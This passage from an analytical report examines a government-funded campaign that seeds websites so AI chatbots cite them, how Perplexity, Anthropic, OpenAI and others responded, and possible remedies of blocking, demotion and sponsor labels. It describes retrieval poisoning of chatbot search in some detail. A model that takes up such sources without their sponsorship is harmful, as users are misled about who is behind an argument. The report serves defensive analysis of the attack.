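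The links are useful because Drop Site could see from them that Perplexity had found Allyvia. But people can't judge an argument properly without knowing who is making it, and to find out who was behind Allyvia, a user had to open the page and reach the legal notice at the bottom. If a fifth of users clicked the link and a tenth of those reached the notice, only 2 percent of users would learn that Israel paid for the site. The real figures are unknown, but a one-word "Yes" gives people little reason to click.

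Calcalist, the Israeli business daily behind CTech, made the related point about Hanover that a traditional search engine shows competing sources, whereas a chatbot can present a single synthesized answer. Search users have to choose among the results themselves, but Perplexity had already selected its sources before its user saw Allyvia's name.

Multiple sources help only if they are independent. An answer about technological cooperation could link to Innovascope, Econora and Allyvia and look well supported, even though Israel had paid for all three. Shah's statement also didn't explain why Perplexity failed to flag Paxpoint's sponsor when Drop Site asked about that site by name.

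### Anthropic

Anthropic made its statement four months earlier, in March 2026, in response to different questions. It told the Washington Examiner, for *Israel funds front websites*, that Claude searches the web through other companies' infrastructure, so its results can vary. Anthropic added that it regularly reviews cases in which Claude has shown users low-quality sources and works to make such cases less likely.

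Claude's search can exclude named sites, even though Anthropic relies on search engines it doesn't own. In the Global Disinformation Index's experiment, an exclusion list kept the listed sites out of nearly all of Claude's search results. Anthropic could do the same for the Clock Tower network.

The review process works best on sources that appear often. If Claude cited Allyvia in one relevant answer in a hundred, reviewers might never see an example. A new site could also keep appearing in answers until someone noticed it.

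It is also unclear whether the network's articles would count as low quality. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft in August that language models favor concrete statistics and strong citations, and that Hanover's articles have both. Parscale's team aimed for both as well. A reviewer who judged only the text might approve an article without considering who paid for it. Anthropic's statement, as the paper reported it, didn't mention sponsorship.

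No published test has found Claude citing the network. This could be because of Anthropic's reviews, or because Claude's search service never ranked the sites highly.

### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Google declined to comment to the Washington Examiner, and OpenAI didn't respond. Microsoft has made no known statement about the campaign, and no one is known to have asked it for one before July.

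Of these three companies, Microsoft has the most to explain. It runs its own search engine, so it can't attribute Copilot's results to another company's, and Drop Site found that Copilot cited the network and failed to flag Paxpoint's sponsor. Google also runs its own search engine, but Gemini did flag Paxpoint, and only NoonPost, in its summary of the tests, said that Gemini cited the sites.

Other coverage adds little. In April, Axios quoted no AI company and mentioned requesting comment only from Israel's foreign ministry, which didn't respond. Ynetnews's summary of the Wall Street Journal's July investigation included statements from Parscale, Salem Media and SparkFire but none from a chatbot maker. 404 Media asked Piro and the Hanover Institute for comment in August and heard from neither. According to Midlane, Politico got a statement from Piro but not from Havas or Hanover. It is unclear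 whether Politico, the Guardian or the Journal received anything from OpenAI or Perplexity. The AI Incident Database's entry on Hanover names those two companies as developers but includes no response from either.

A company that doesn't comment may still have acted. It has a reason not to announce changes to its search results, since contractors could adapt to them. Midlane found no Hanover citations a week after Politico's report. An unannounced demotion could explain this, but differences in wording or chance could explain it equally well. Stronger evidence of a demotion would be a site that disappeared from a chatbot's answers while still ranking highly in the search engine the chatbot uses.

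### OpenAI's bans on influence operations

OpenAI acts publicly against some influence operations and has published threat reports since early 2024. These reports mainly cover people who misuse its models, whereas Parscale's sites could influence ChatGPT without anyone at his firm opening an account.

OpenAI wrote in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), that such operators typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. On 10 June, it announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) attributes some of the accounts to a private technology company working for Chinese provincial governments.

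Israel's arrangement with Clock Tower X is similar to the Chinese operation in that a government pays a private firm to influence Americans. But the Chinese operators used virtual private networks to get around OpenAI's ban on access from China, and one of their documents described creating social media accounts that could evade detection. Clock Tower X, by contrast, registered with the Justice Department and files its articles there.

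A case in August more closely resembled Hanover. Fortune (2026) reported on the 27th that OpenAI had banned Russian users who promoted the International Burke Institute, partly through invented people on social media. The institute describes itself as an Israel-based community of experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute's website lists at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Hanover's website also looks like a research institute's, but its footer discloses the Israeli sponsor.

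Banning the people who promote a site doesn't stop ChatGPT from finding the site in a web search. So even if OpenAI banned Clock Tower X, as it banned the Burke Institute's promoters, ChatGPT could still cite Allyvia.

The campaign's text messages are more like OpenAI's usual cases than the campaign's websites are. Ynetnews reported that AI-written messages went out under names such as Emma and Sarah, from a group called "Friends for Peace" that doesn't appear to exist as a nonprofit or a company. SparkFire, which manages the messages, says people are involved throughout the conversations. Ynetnews didn't say which company's model wrote the messages.

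OpenAI's June announcement described its opponents as "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", but the company had previously acted against a pro-Israel campaign. Michigan Public (2024) reported that OpenAI and Meta had both disrupted a campaign by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, whose fake accounts praised Israel's military and posed as Jewish students and African-Americans, among others. This is some evidence that OpenAI does not overlook campaigns for democratic governments, at least when they involve fake people.

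### Blocking the sites

The most forceful remedy would be to remove the network's roughly ten domains from search results and training text. The list is short, and Clock Tower X has already identified the sites to the US government. Each AI company would have to filter them out of its training text itself, because Common Crawl excludes pages mainly at their publishers' request, and Parscale wants his included.

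A determined client can replace blocked sites quickly. Thakker (2026) reported in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda* on 22 September that another Israeli-funded site, IsraelFact.com, had published at least 119 articles in a month, each with a question as its headline. A company that blocked Allyvia and Hanover in August would have needed to block IsraelFact too a few weeks later.

Blocking a whole domain also removes pages that few people would object to. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers to 20 questions with Reddit's search results for the same questions. It reported that ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit's results supported it by about seven to one. The method may be poor, but the article argues against an antisemitic myth, and blocking Hanover's site would remove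 it along with the articles about Gaza. Someone who asks what Paxpoint is would also get a better answer from a chatbot that can open the site and read its notice.

The case for blocking is even harder to make for IsraelFact, whose disclaimer begins "Israel pays for this site" and adds that its operators are registered as a foreign agent. Such advocacy is lawful, and a user may want to know how the Israeli government defends its policies. A company that blocked these sites but continued to cite other governments' outlets would be taking a side. But a rule against citing any government-funded outlet would exclude Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and possibly public broadcasters such as the BBC. Chatbots would then lose far more original reporting on Gaza than they would by blocking only Parscale's sites.

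### Ranking them lower

Demotion is milder, because a chatbot could still use the sites when a user asked for them or when it found nothing better. This is also its main weakness, because on the narrow questions that produced the Clock Tower citations, Allyvia could drop several places and still be among the pages the chatbot reads. Demotion would work better on broad questions about the war, but the sites already face strong competition there.

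Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that the work was meant to ensure that a client's facts "are eligible" to be part of the conversation. An AI company could demote a page and still leave it eligible. It is harder to decide which sources should rank above that page. Human rights groups, think tanks and newspapers all have views on the war, and some think tanks take money from governments. Publishing the ranking rule would show contractors what to avoid, but if the company kept it secret, outsiders couldn't check whether it treated Israeli, Qatari and Russian material alike.

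### Labeling them with the FARA register

A label addresses the problem Drop Site documented, that users saw the source without its sponsor. The link under Perplexity's "Yes" could have read "Allyvia, published on behalf of the State of Israel". The user could then discount the source without clicking on it, and the site would remain available. The label wouldn't make the answer more balanced, though the model might treat the source more cautiously if it received the sponsor's name with the text.

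To build such a label, a company would collect the materials that foreign agents file with the Justice Department, extract the website addresses and record the government behind each one. When its chatbot retrieved a page from one of those addresses, the software would add that government's name to the link and to the text given to the model. Because the label would depend on the address, it would appear even if the chatbot used only a passage from the middle of the page.

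The filings contain enough information for this. Poulson identified nine brands from roughly 100 of Clock Tower X's filings. A page by Allyvia (2026), which Clock Tower X filed on 4 February, shows the site's address only a few lines from the statement that the material is distributed for Israel. The register can also be nearly up to date. Hanover's Rothschild article is marked as updated on 6 August and reached the Justice Department the next day.

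People would still need to check the list. Fact Signal's filed article on Iran links to the Jerusalem Post in a footnote, so software that extracted every address could label an independent newspaper as Israeli government material. Checking a few dozen sites for each contractor is manageable for companies of this size.

The sponsors would find it hard to object to a chatbot naming them, because both have already disclosed their role. Parscale defends his sites by pointing to his FARA filings, and Hanover argues on its website that its work isn't anonymous because the footer and the public register name the registrant.

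However, a label based on FARA alone would be uneven, because it would miss governments that hide their work. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, told the Journal that Israel is on track to spend more than any other country on influence efforts known to the US government, according to Ynetnews. Israeli sites might carry the label more often than others, while the International Burke Institute, whose promoters concealed their location, would carry none. Users could take a missing label as a sign of independence, and contractors would have another reason not to register.

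The companies could reduce this problem by adding sites that their own investigators have traced to a government. OpenAI, for instance, already has findings on the Burke Institute. State-funded news organizations would need different wording, because Qatar funding Al Jazeera is different from Israel paying a contractor to write Allyvia's articles.
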